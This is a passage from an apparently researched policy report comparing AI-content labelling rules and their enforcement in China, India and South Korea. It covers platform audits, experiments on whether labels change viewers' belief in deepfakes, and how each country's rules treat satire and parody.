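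Human reviewers could check the flags, but at one minute each, 92,500 flags would take about 190 people working eight-hour days. It would take less work to run the detector only on files that have neither a hidden mark nor a user declaration, and to send reviewers the flagged files spreading fastest.

The numbers are much larger in China. OCPL reports that people there upload more than 130 million videos a day. If 95 per cent of those are genuine, a 1 per cent false alarm rate would put a notice on more than 1.2 million genuine videos daily. Users of Xiaohongshu and Weibo already commonly complain that platforms have marked their own writing as AI-made, and some digital artists now livestream their work to prove that they drew it. Chinese platforms can label a video as only suspected to be AI-made, whereas a wrong flag in India labels a genuine video as synthetic.

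### How much do platforms label?

Liu and colleagues tested only publicly available detectors, so the private systems of Douyin or YouTube may be better. Outsiders can measure those systems by uploading AI-made files and counting how many get labelled.

In October 2025, Indicator, a news site that covers digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second round in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

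By September the results were better. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 files with ten popular tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61 per cent), ranging from 41 per cent on X to 82 per cent on Instagram. The researchers found machine-readable AI signals in 15 of the 17 files, so in most of the failures the platform only had to read a mark already in the file, not recognise a good fake.

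Rijsbosch and colleagues also looked at what people post. They collected 10,722 posts by searching for terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", along with explicit AI terms, and examined 500 by hand. They found 43 deepfakes among the posts from the non-AI searches, and 14 of these, also 33 per cent, had a platform's AI label. The sample is small, and the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of AI, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

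Even when Instagram labelled AI content, only 60 per cent of the labels in the larger collection were visible without opening the post's description, which would fit poorly with India's requirement that labels be prominent. The audit concerned EU law, and platforms may treat Indian or Korean uploads differently, but there is little reason to expect better detection in those countries.

No comparable audit of Chinese platforms, with a known number of AI-made uploads, seems to exist. Since May 2026 the CAC has required video platforms to make every uploader choose one of six descriptions, including "contains AI-generated content" and "no label needed". The nearest equivalent to an audit is a test in June by the state broadcaster, in which CCTV News (2026) tried to post on 12 platforms. Ten enforced the choice, while JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao let the reporter publish without choosing. The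 test checked only whether the menu appeared, and did not measure how many uploaders choose truthfully.

Other checks in China are anecdotal. OCPL reports that a researcher found many unlabelled AI videos on Xiaohongshu in February 2026, and its author still found them there and on WeChat's video channels in early June. According to Sina Finance (2026), reporters who browsed AI-made micro-dramas (serials in very short episodes) in September found labels on most but not all of them. The article gives no sample size.

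AI companies could help by letting the public check files for their marks. California and the EU now require tools for this, and EBU Spotlight (2026) notes that Meta and TikTok introduced theirs in recent months. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a review of 13 companies, conducted with WITNESS. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool, and only one of the other six companies' tools recognised all the images made by its own company's generator.

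### China: large campaigns and a few named companies

The CAC enforces the labelling rules mainly through campaigns. In each one, it directs platforms to search for a type of content for some weeks and then publishes totals. All the figures below come from officials.

| Announced in 2026 | Target | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | AI content without labels | 543,000 | 13,421 |
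| March | Short videos without the required labels for AI, invented drama or staged marketing | 37,000 | 3,400 |
| May | Fake, misleading or hard-to-verify short videos since January | 520,000 | 68,000 |
| First phase of an AI campaign, from April | AI misuse in general | Over 6 million | 26,000 |
| September, second phase | AI misuse in general | 5.61 million | 49,000 |

Only the February campaign specifically targeted missing AI labels, since the March one also covered labels for invented drama and staged marketing. According to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026), the February violations also included fabricated stories and impersonation, which would be unlawful even with a label. MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) attributes the March deletions to six platforms, and Yicai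 Global (2026) gives the totals for May. The periods may overlap, so adding the rows together would probably count some items twice.

The large AI campaign began in April. Its first phase also dealt with 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists the second phase's targets as false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. The list does not include missing labels, although the CAC says that chatbots such as Doubao and Qwen have tightened their labelling and that phone makers' app stores have rechecked apps.

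Together the two phases removed about 11.6 million items in roughly five months, less than a tenth of the number of videos that people in China upload in one day. Nobody outside the government can tell what share of the unlabelled material this was. A rising total could mean there are more fakes, platforms are looking harder, or officials have widened the scope. OCPL sees the campaigns as a deterrent that keeps non-compliance within tolerable limits, which seems more realistic than seeing them as an attempt to find all unlabelled content.

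Platforms also act for their own reasons. According to OCPL, Xiaohongshu reported more than a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026. Over 800,000 were accounts that AI ran automatically, which threaten a business built on contact between people. Fewer than 150,000 were fake AI-generated posts.

The most informative case for developers came on 28 April, when the CAC announced action against three ByteDance services, the Jianying and Maoxiang apps and the Jimeng AI website, for failing to implement the labelling requirements effectively. Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) reports that the regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law and penalised the people responsible, but gave no details. China Daily (2026) lists inquiries, orders to correct and warnings among the measures. The regulator began with the mildest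 measures even though ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies. Jimeng is the Chinese name of Dreamina, the generator that gives paying customers files without a visible label, but it is not clear whether that practice contributed to the case.

Chinese police pursue individuals, usually for the falsehood itself. On 24 November the Ministry of Public Security published ten cases of AI-made rumours from 2026. In one, a user surnamed Ma made a video of tourists fleeing as the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsed. Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) reports that police took "criminal compulsory measures" against Ma, which range from bail to arrest. A label might have reduced public panic, but Ma wanted attention and had no reason to add one.

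By October the CAC was also running a two-month campaign against false identities in short videos. Zhang Limei points out in Workers' Daily (2026) that some of the accounts causing concern had labelled their videos correctly. Software that searches for missing labels would not have flagged them.

### India: notices and court orders

MeitY does not appear to publish running totals like the CAC's. India's public record consists mostly of advisories, individual notices and court orders.

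The best-known notice came in January 2026, seven weeks before the labelling rules took effect. The ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the sexualised pictures Grok was making. Officials later said X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. The notice relied on platforms' older duties over obscene material.

Courts have mostly dealt with celebrities' rights over their names, faces and voices. In September 2025, for example, the Delhi High Court ordered Google and others to take down pages that exploited the actor Aishwarya Rai Bachchan's likeness, including AI-made images. Such orders can work quickly, but the claimant usually has to find the pages and list their addresses. Someone on a schoolteacher's salary cannot pay lawyers to do this every week, as a film star can.

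Since February the government has mostly answered questions in Parliament and sent further advisories. By early December no court appeared to have ruled that a platform had lost safe harbour over a missing label.

MeitY could learn more at little cost. Large platforms already have to publish monthly reports on complaints and removals, and the ministry could ask them to add how many uploads users declared as synthetic, how many their software flagged and how many flags users successfully challenged. It could also test platforms itself. Indicator, a small newsroom, published its 516 test posts in three weeks. A government laboratory could repeat the test in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali, using files that had already passed through WhatsApp.

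### South Korea: advice during the grace period

South Korea's science ministry has so far advised companies rather than punished them, mainly through its guidelines and help desk. By early December it did not appear to have announced any order or fine over a missing label under the AI Basic Act. Officials have searched systematically for deepfakes only during elections.

The ministry's task will be easier than India's or China's when the grace period ends, because the Act regulates tools. An official can check whether an image generator marks its output without a detector, by opening an account, requesting a lifelike portrait and inspecting the downloaded file. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested ten tools in much the same way, using 17 files. The ministry could test every popular generator in the country each month and send an order to any company whose tool failed.

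This method would say nothing about what Koreans see on social networks, which the Act largely leaves alone.

### Private models, foreign tools and closed chats

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. A person who runs one at home can skip the step that adds a mark, and no company has a record of the output. The only remaining checks are the uploader's declaration, which a forger will not make, and the platform's detection software. Liang and colleagues found that reviewers recognised 69 per cent of videos from open-source generators, against 53 per cent from closed commercial ones. Videos from open models were somewhat easier to spot in mid-2026, but open models usually catch up with closed ones within months.

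Foreign tools cause a similar problem for a different reason. They have a company behind them, but it answers to another government. OCPL notes that people in China can use overseas generators and post the results at home. This would still be possible if every provider in China complied fully. The new marking duties in California and the EU should help all three countries, because many popular generators must comply with them. But this depends on platforms reading the marks, and in the September audit they often did not.

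Private messaging is the hardest of the three to reach. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, which means the company cannot scan a video on its servers. It would have to check each file on the user's phone before encryption, which would amount to inspecting private conversations.

Sharing through messaging apps also makes later detection harder. A clip with a cloned voice or a faked riot may pass through a dozen family groups before somebody posts it publicly on a social network, and each app may compress it again. This compression may remove the pixel traces that the network's software was trained to find.

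## Do labels change what viewers believe?

In most experiments published in 2025 and 2026, labelling a false picture or video made people somewhat less likely to believe it, though many still did. Labels also made people doubt true posts, and in some experiments made unlabelled posts seem more genuine. The largest experiments took place in North America and Europe, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to viewers in India, China and South Korea.

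### Do viewers notice the label?

Small labels are easy to miss. For *Human or AI?*, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) recruited 2,472 people in Canada, rebuilt each person's Facebook feed and added two AI-made posts to it. Some people saw no label, some saw a line of small text at the top of the post, and some saw a cover that hid the post until they removed it.

People who saw the small text were as likely to believe the posts, and to say they would share them, as people who saw no label. In both groups, 39 per cent said the labelling had effectively told them that the posts were AI-made, which suggests that few of them had paid much attention. Among people who saw the cover, 60 per cent said this.

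News readers also remember little about where a picture came from. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label. Many readers later thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct such mistakes.

### Belief in false pictures and videos

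Labels have a modest effect on belief when people look at them. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with a misleading AI-made image. In two experiments, labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a similar reduction of 0.27 among 877 German Instagram users. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely), and the label "AI-generated" lowered the average rating by 0.09.

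*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a small "AI-Generated" label in the top right corner of pictures, with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Participants correctly rejected false claims illustrated with AI images 84.9 per cent of the time with the label and 82.1 per cent without it. The label could only help a little, because most people already disbelieved these claims.

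A warning that is hard to miss has more effect, but many viewers still rely on the fake. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a video of a fictional local official apparently admitting to a bribe, and another of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Each had a real version, with an actor, and a deepfake version. Before watching, some viewers read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that the video they were about to see was a deepfake. The table shows how many viewers judged the person guilty based on the video.

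| Warning | Official, deepfake | Official, real video | Influencer, deepfake | Influencer, real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 90% | 88% | 83% |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 63% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 47% | 66% | 56% | 79% |

When background noise drowned out the official's confession, only 10 per cent relied on the video to judge him guilty. The specific warning therefore removed only about half of the deepfake's influence. Some viewers did not believe the warning, but that explains only part of the remaining influence. Half of those who accepted that the influencer's video was fake still relied on it to conclude that she had eaten meat.

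Each group had only 34 to 60 people, and the people in the videos were invented, so some participants may have treated the fake as part of a story they were supposed to follow. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested 1,250 British adults in each of two experiments. Their deepfake showed a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt but did not remove the video's influence, even though the warning had appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds. The researchers note that real labels are often subtle and may therefore work less well.

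Labels on written arguments seem to achieve even less. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, a 2026 paper with 1,601 American participants, found that the messages it tested moved readers' views on public policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of the readers told that an AI model or a human expert had written the message, 92 per cent believed the label, but the labels made no significant difference to how far their views moved.

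It makes sense that labels affect pictures and arguments differently, because a picture of a flooded street is evidence only if a camera took it, while the strength of an argument for paying student athletes depends on its reasons, whoever wrote it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) fits this explanation. Among 3,861 British adults, a label made a news article seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy it discussed. The visible labels that China requires on some text may therefore inform readers that an essay is AI-generated without making it much less persuasive.

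### Wording and prominence

Wittenberg and colleagues also compared label wordings. "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "Manipulated" by 0.27, and a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people by 0.34. The "AI-Generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post, while labels in the same experiment that did not mention AI made them less likely to say they would.

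Pawelczyk and colleagues found no such difference in Germany, where the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" worked equally well. They suspect that people treat any label as a general sign to be careful and don't think much about its wording.

Stronger words would also be inaccurate for some content in a system that labels everything realistic. An Indian company could not honestly put "manipulated" on a consenting presenter's avatar reading the weather. The wording in China's standard describes only how the content was made, so it is accurate for both the avatar and a fraud but does not help viewers tell them apart.

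More detailed labels may not change behaviour either. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, tested labels on AI-made images with 105 people. Participants found the more detailed labels clearer, but were no more or less willing to engage with the posts.

Making labels more prominent had its strongest effect on whether people saw a post. In the Canadian experiment, the cover cut the share who remembered seeing one of the two posts from 67 to 43 per cent, and the other from 46 to 39 per cent. People who removed the cover and saw the post believed it as readily as everyone else. Such a cover works more like partial removal than a label, and would be excessive for a harmless avatar.

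### True posts and honest creators

AI-made images can illustrate true stories, and in an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants were less likely to believe a true claim when the AI image accompanying it was labelled. Overall, participants who saw labels were worse at telling true claims from false ones than those who saw none. That difference was tiny and only just statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the labels did not help.

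*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint on two experiments with 11,044 people, reports the same problem with political news. Labels made people less likely to believe posts and less willing to share them, even when the claims were true. *It Works When It Works*, a preprint on political images, reports that labels effectively made people aware that AI had been used but did not affect whether they thought the content was true. Labels therefore reliably show people how a picture was made, but their effect on belief depends more on the material and how researchers ask about it.

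Wrong labels do the most damage when the footage is genuine. In the table above, telling viewers that the official's real confession was a deepfake cut the share who relied on it from 90 to 66 per cent. A wrong label could therefore help a corrupt official. This risk matters particularly in India, where the rules have no milder "suspected" notice.

The effect of labels on the creator's reputation is less clear. Adena and colleagues found that readers who believed a news picture was AI-made rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower and were less interested in its newsletter by a similar amount, even when the picture was a real photograph. Labels slightly reduced the penalty, perhaps because readers gave the outlet some credit for being open. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, a 2026 experiment with 617 people, found that labels made videos seem less authentic but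 did not directly change trust or willingness to share.

If labels do make viewers trust honest creators less, the declaration systems in India and China give creators an incentive to hide their use of AI. A history teacher who declares that she used AI to reconstruct a battle gets a label and perhaps a more sceptical audience. She could avoid both by denying it, unless the platform's software detected the AI.

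### Posts without a label

Once people know that a platform labels AI content, they may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect, and it matters because platforms miss many fakes.

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their experiment to measure whether labelling some pictures changes how people rate unlabelled ones. Each participant saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six of them AI-made, and in the groups with labels, three of those six were labelled. People in these groups rated unlabelled pictures 0.019 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than people who saw no labels, an increase about a fifth the size of the label's direct effect. The increase was clearer for genuine photographs (0.024) than for unlabelled AI images (0.011, not statistically significant), but the sample was too small to establish whether the two differ.

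Labelling some images as AI-generated may make unlabelled ones seem more authentic. The evidence for this is moderate, and the effect looks small. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports it, in a much larger sample. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall change, because labels made later unlabelled images seem more authentic but also made people more suspicious in general, and the two reactions cancelled out.

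By a rough calculation, labelling lowers average belief in fakes as long as a platform labels more than about 17 per cent of them. This assumes that a label lowers belief in a fake by 0.091, as in Germany, and that labelling raises belief in every unlabelled fake by 0.019. Western platforms labelled 61 per cent of test uploads in the September 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, well above this threshold. But the average does not account for how harmful each fake is. A platform may label thousands of hobbyists' landscapes and miss one fake video of a bank collapse, which viewers then trust more because other media are labelled.

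Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims accompanied by real photographs. Better detection cannot solve this problem, because the photographs are not AI-generated. For example, none of the three countries requires an AI label on a genuine picture of a 2015 flood posted as today's news, and a viewer who has learned to look for labels may trust the picture more because it has none.

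One possible remedy is to label genuine material as well. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which adding "Verified" labels to some headlines removed the extra trust in unlabelled ones. Content Credentials could support similar labels for photographs by showing that a file came from a camera.

### Evidence from China, India and South Korea

In the Chinese study *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) showed 433 people in China short science posts with and without an AI label. GPT-4 wrote the posts, which imitated the style of Weibo, according to The Debrief. The researchers checked that some were accurate and that others resembled common rumours. The label made the accurate posts less credible and the false ones more credible. If that result holds up, the label did the reverse of what regulators want. One possible reason is that some readers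 regard AI as impartial, which would make a rumour seem less like gossip.

Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested labels close to the notices that Chinese law prescribes, in two online experiments with 760 people that simulated TikTok and Bilibili, a Chinese video site. Ambiguous labels such as "suspected AI-generated" made people more likely to avoid the content than clear labels or no label did. They attribute this to the discomfort of conflicting information. Avoidance is useful when a clip is fake, but it penalises an illustrator whose own drawing the software has wrongly flagged. It could also penalise honest users, since under China's rules content that they truthfully declare as AI-generated gets only a "may be" notice.

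Two other Chinese projects tested labels outside online surveys. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 60 students at a high school in Henan as they read AI-generated news with no disclosure, a simple one or a detailed one. With so few students, it could detect only large differences between the groups. Deng and Qian (2026) registered a randomised trial, *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, which compares four kinds of AI tag with no tag on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. A trial on a working platform should be a better guide to ordinary behaviour than a survey in which people know they are being studied.

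Much less evidence exists for India. Lockhart and Tessono describe a 2023 comparison of nine label terms in five countries, including India and China. Participants associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whereas they understood "AI-generated" as a description of how the content was made, and it did not prompt them to ask whether the content was true. The experiment tested what the terms mean to people, not whether a label changes belief in a particular video. Spearing and colleagues used an Indian-accented deepfake, but their viewers were British. Those viewers found it more convincing than the British-accented version, possibly because flaws are harder to hear in an unfamiliar accent, so listeners in India might react quite differently.

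We know of no experiment on how South Koreans respond to AI labels, though some may exist. The science ministry could commission one before it revises its guidelines. A few thousand participants and the ministry's own sample labels would be enough.

### Corner text, prominent notices and one-time notices

China's minimum label is closest to the corner text that Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested, which raised correct rejections by less than three percentage points. Their text was black on white and stayed on the picture. jeffxiong's *The Label Mandate* describes Douyin's label as a small, semi-transparent notice in the lower left-hand corner, which is probably easier to overlook. The label inside a video file has to last only two seconds. None of these experiments tested a label that disappears, but it is very unlikely to work better than one that stays.

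India's "prominent" notice could have no measurable effect, like the small line of text in the Canadian feeds, or it could roughly halve a deepfake's influence, like the warning that Clark and Lewandowsky placed before their videos. A company could call either design prominent, and a platform that earns money from views has a reason to choose the weakest notice it can defend. MeitY would therefore do better to test some designs and publish the results than to set another percentage. The rule for audio is more promising, because a spoken notice at the start is hard to miss.

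The closest, though not exact, match in the experiments to South Korea's one-time notice inside a service is the general warning that deepfakes exist. It did not make viewers more likely to identify the official's video as fake, but it made them less willing to rely on his confession, even when the confession was real. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings because they spread distrust. That objection is weaker for a Korean image generator, where everything the user sees is AI-made.

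## How do the rules treat satire, parody and art?

A warning that viewers cannot miss is the most effective way to stop a fake from misleading them, but it can also ruin a joke. Of the three countries' labelling laws, only South Korea's addresses this problem, by letting companies label artistic works in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. South Korea also excludes satire and parody from its new law on false information. India's rules mention neither satire nor parody. China's labelling measures make no allowance for humour, and other Chinese rules forbid much political humour even when it is labelled.

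### What a label does to a joke

Some jokes depend on fooling the viewer for a moment. In a deadpan sketch, a minister might announce that the government will end a drought by taxing umbrellas, and viewers gradually realise it is fake. A notice at the start saying the video is AI-generated would spoil the joke. Parodies that are absurd from the first frame, such as a president playing football against dinosaurs, lose almost nothing if "AI-generated" appears in the corner.

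The timing of the label matters as much as its size. China requires a label on the opening picture for at least two seconds. This is the worst point for a deadpan sketch, but the rest of the video can run without a label. India's spoken notice has the same effect on a comic impression made with a cloned voice. India's pending proposal to keep the label on screen throughout would do more damage to a sketch that relies on a slow reveal. A label at the end would suit comedians best, but viewers who swipe away early would never see it.

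Some satirists label their work anyway, because a label is evidence that they did not mean to deceive anyone. That evidence is useful if the person they mocked complains to the police.

### President Yoon's "confession"

The best-known Korean case began before any of the labelling rules existed. On 23 November 2023 a video appeared on TikTok in which President Yoon Suk Yeol seemed to denounce his own government. The video's title called it a fictionalised confession. Lead Stories' *South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol Did NOT Make 'Confession Of Conscience'* (2024) quotes a line in which he says that his dictionary contains political revenge but nothing about people's livelihoods. Early reports described the 46-second clip as a deepfake, but according to The Nation's *Fake compilation video featuring President Yoon goes viral*, its maker had cut up and rearranged a television speech from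 Yoon's 2022 election campaign.

Officials acted three months later, about seven weeks before the general election of April 2024. On 23 February, at the request of the police, the Korea Communications Standards Commission, which then policed online content, unanimously decided to block the video because it was likely to mislead. Asia Business Daily's *Police Launch Forced Investigation into 'SNS President Deepfake Video'* reported that police also carried out a search to identify the poster. Yoon's party had filed a criminal complaint, and police booked ten people for defamation: the video's creator, a man in his fifties, and nine people who had shared it. The word "detain" in the headline of Asia Business Daily's *Police Detain 10 Individuals* appears to be a mistranslation, since the article describes only the booking.

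The government argued that the maker's intentions did not excuse the video. According to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, Yoon's spokesperson expressed serious concern that some news outlets were calling it satire or defending it because its title marked it as fictional. This concern had some basis, as the South China Morning Post reports that people often dropped the full title when they shared the clip, so many viewers never saw the only notice that it was fictional. Experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky also suggest that even viewers who saw the notice may not have dismissed the confession entirely.

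But the early confusion is weaker evidence for the government than it looks. Lawmakers and journalists speculated that the clip was a deepfake, so they already doubted it was genuine. They misjudged how it was made but were right to doubt that Yoon had confessed. The National Union of Media Workers asked how the video could be anything but satire when its creator had announced that it was fiction, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korea’s Yoon accused of using ‘fake news’ crackdown to gag dissent*. At a protest outside the Seoul police headquarters, the union's chairman quoted Yoon's own remark that satire is a citizen's right (Open Net, 2024). A network of 16 civil society groups encouraged people to post the video in protest.

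In November 2024 the police dropped the case against one person who had shared the video, citing a lack of evidence. Open Net (2025), which gave him legal support, argues that the video clearly indicated that it was fictional and that no reasonable person would think Yoon had said those things. It also argues that satire cannot be defamation because it expresses an opinion and does not state facts. The cases against the creator and some of the others were still with prosecutors in June 2025. Investigators had reportedly searched some suspects' homes and phones and banned them from travelling.

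The fictional title may have helped one man after nine months, but it did not prevent the block or the investigation. A notice inside the picture would have been more useful to everyone, because most copies would have kept it. If officials worried that viewers might be misled, they could also have asked platforms to add one, which would have been much milder than blocking the video.

### South Korea's provisions on art and satire

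The AI Basic Act would not have applied to the Yoon video, because its maker used no AI. If he had used an AI tool, the company supplying it would have had to label the video. Shin & Kim say that a video deepfake must normally carry the label throughout. An article from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, points out that the company must still label artistic works and may change only how it does so. A short film could presumably carry the label in its opening titles instead of in every scene.

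The exception for art is difficult for artists to use because the toolmaker has to apply it. A company whose video generator is asked for a video of a president confessing cannot tell whether the customer is a satirist or a fraudster. Unless it asks, the safest course is to give both the same permanent label. Either customer may then crop the label off without breaking the Act.

The exception suits companies that control the finished work, such as game publishers. Inven Global's *The AI Basic Act is in Effect* reports the argument that players already know the game world is invented, so a notice each time an AI-generated character speaks would break their immersion for little benefit. Visible labels are less of a concern for makers of webtoons and animation, who can comply with invisible marks, but Anime News Network reports that they still worry about how broadly officials will define "AI-generated".

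The amended Network Act, in force since July 2026, deals with satire more directly. Its ban on spreading false or manipulated information does not cover satire or parody, according to BKL's *Korea Tightens Rules on False and Manipulated Information* (2025). The Act defines manipulated information as content altered to mislead people into believing it is factual. The ban applies only to people who know the information is false or manipulated, intend to cause harm or make an unjust profit, and infringe someone's rights or the public interest. Two other provisions help satirists. A court may excuse a publisher who acted in the public interest from the Act's fivefold damages, and a claimant may not seek those damages to obstruct legitimate criticism. A defendant can ask the court for an early ruling on whether the claimant is doing so.

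The South Korean government says it does not judge individual posts, according to the news agency Yonhap (2026). Platforms decide whether a clip is satire under their own policies, so one may remove a parody that another leaves up. Naver, Kakao and other Korean platforms can refer difficult cases to the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), a private body whose guidelines also exclude opinions, satire and parody.

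So far KISO has used the power sparingly. In its first published results, on 2 September, none of 23 posts met the legal test (변, 2026, *허위·조작 KISO 첫 심의 23건 모두 '해당없음'…3가지 요건 충족 안돼*). On 22 September it found that three of another 11 did and asked its members to remove or block them. Two were misleading advertisements, one of which blamed concrete floor heating for tuberculosis in order to sell clay beds (변, 2026, *KISO 허위조작정보 조치 사례 나왔다…입법조사처는 “규제 재정비 필요”*). The third used an AI-made newspaper page to distort the history of the 1980 Gwangju uprising, in which soldiers killed pro-democracy protesters.

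The newspaper case is the closest of the three to satire, because parodies often imitate front pages. The page's format alone therefore cannot decide the case. The harm and what the poster wanted people to believe matter more. Money can be evidence of motive. In July 2026, for example, police in Busan sent a YouTuber to prosecutors over an AI video of Chinese police officers beating protesters in Seoul. Seoul Shinmun (2026) reports that he had earned more than 10 million won by repeatedly posting fakes about topical issues. But professional comedians also earn money from their videos, so income alone is weak evidence.

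### Other Korean laws that can reach a parody

The satire clause protects people only from the Network Act's rules on false and manipulated information. Defamation remains a crime, and the same amendment raised the maximum fine for defaming someone online with false facts from 50 million to 70 million won. Satire can also lead to copyright charges. Open Net's *Copyright Law Should Not Be Used to Criminalize Political Satire* (2026) objects to a police decision to arrest someone for copyright infringement and obstruction of business over an image made from the broadcaster YTN's material. The image showed President Lee Jae Myung playing drums with the Japanese prime minister, above a YTN caption about prosecutors seeking the death penalty for Yoon. Both parts were genuine, but YTN had broadcast them at different times.

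Open Net argues convincingly on copyright, citing a 2023 Supreme Court decision that altering a work is a crime only if this risks damaging the copyright holder's reputation. The joke was about politicians, not YTN. Open Net is less convincing when it plays down the possibility that some viewers took the image for a real broadcast, since falsely combining two true items can mislead people. However, a correction would have dealt with that. In an earlier case, the government broadcaster KTV filed a copyright complaint against a musician over a parody of Yoon that Open Net describes as clearly labelled. KTV later dropped the complaint.

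Some people also object to AI mockery that no sensible viewer would believe. In November 2026 a video showed the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group dancing to a girl group's song, with AI-swapped faces. ZDNet Korea (2026) cited it in discussing how far platforms should be responsible for fakes that viewers laugh at but that may be crimes against someone else. A bill introduced on 27 August 2026 would forbid malicious mockery, including with generative AI, of people whom the state honours for their service and of their bereaved families, according to ZDNet Korea. The veterans ministry could order corrections, with penalties for ignoring them. Because the bill targets insult rather than deception, a label would presumably be no defence.

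### India: no exemption for parody

India's labelling rules do not mention satire, parody or art. Mondaq lists this as a remaining ambiguity after consultation, because it is unclear how the exclusions for routine editing and good-faith work apply to such work. SabrangIndia, a human rights news site, notes that the definition depends on how content appears to viewers, so it could cover satire.

The exclusions probably do not cover realistic parody, which usually aims to change the meaning of the original. A comedian cannot rely on good faith alone, because it is a condition of the exclusions and not a separate defence.

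India's definition is also wider than the other two in that it covers material artificially altered with a computer, as Mondaq explains, whether or not AI was used. The Yoon video, which could be made with ordinary editing software, would probably have needed a label in India but would not have needed one in China or South Korea.

In India, a label may also keep a realistic parody from counting as one of the deceptive fakes that Rule 3(3) forbids. Without a label, a comedian has to rely on viewers recognising the parody.

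### The fact-check rule that Kunal Kamra challenged

A comedian helped to defeat one part of India's IT Rules in court. In April 2023 the government amended the rules to let its own fact-check unit identify "fake, false or misleading" content about the central government's business. A platform that did not observe the rules could lose its safe harbour (Supreme Court of India, 2024). Kunal Kamra, a political stand-up comedian, challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court because he feared arbitrary censorship of his work. The Editors Guild of India and associations of magazines and broadcasters also brought petitions.

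At an early hearing, the judges said the amendment did not seem to protect parody and satire, according to Bar and Bench. The government replied that a flag from the unit would not lead to automatic removal. That was true, but a platform that kept a comedian's flagged post up would have risked losing its protection from lawsuits.

The court split in January 2024. Justice Gautam Patel found the amendment vague and a form of censorship, while Justice Neela Gokhale upheld it as serving the public interest and people's access to authentic information, according to SFLC.in's *Kunal Kamra v. Union of India*. A third judge, Atul Chandurkar, broke the tie on 20 September 2024. He held that the amendment violated the constitutional rights to equality, free expression and the practice of a profession, and that the words "fake, false and misleading" were too vague, NDTV reported. Six days later a two-judge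 bench formally declared the amendment unconstitutional, according to MyInd's *Bombay High Court rules in favour of Kunal Kamra* (2024).

The ruling does not exempt parody from the labelling rules. The court rejected a government power to judge claims about the government, whereas a label discloses only how someone made a video. The objection to vague wording is more relevant to Rule 3(3), because "likely to deceive" is hardly more precise than "misleading" and the platform again risks its safe harbour. The government could answer that under Rule 3(3) the platform, not an official, makes the first judgement. Kamra returned to court in 2026 with a petition about the removal of online content.

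### China: the label is the smaller problem

China's labelling measures contain no exemption for satire, parody or art, although they leave room for special rules on film-making and artistic creation. Content rules matter far more for political humour than labelling rules do. Article 6 of the 2023 deep synthesis provisions forbids using such services for material that harms the country's image or disrupts social order, and the interim measures on generative AI require providers and users to uphold "core socialist values". Neither has an exception for jokes. Human comedians face similar limits. In May 2023 Beijing officials imposed penalties of about 14.7 million yuan on the comedy company Xiaoguo after one of its performers used a military slogan in a joke about stray dogs. In serious cases, insulting the country's official heroes and martyrs is also a crime, punishable by up to three years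 in prison.

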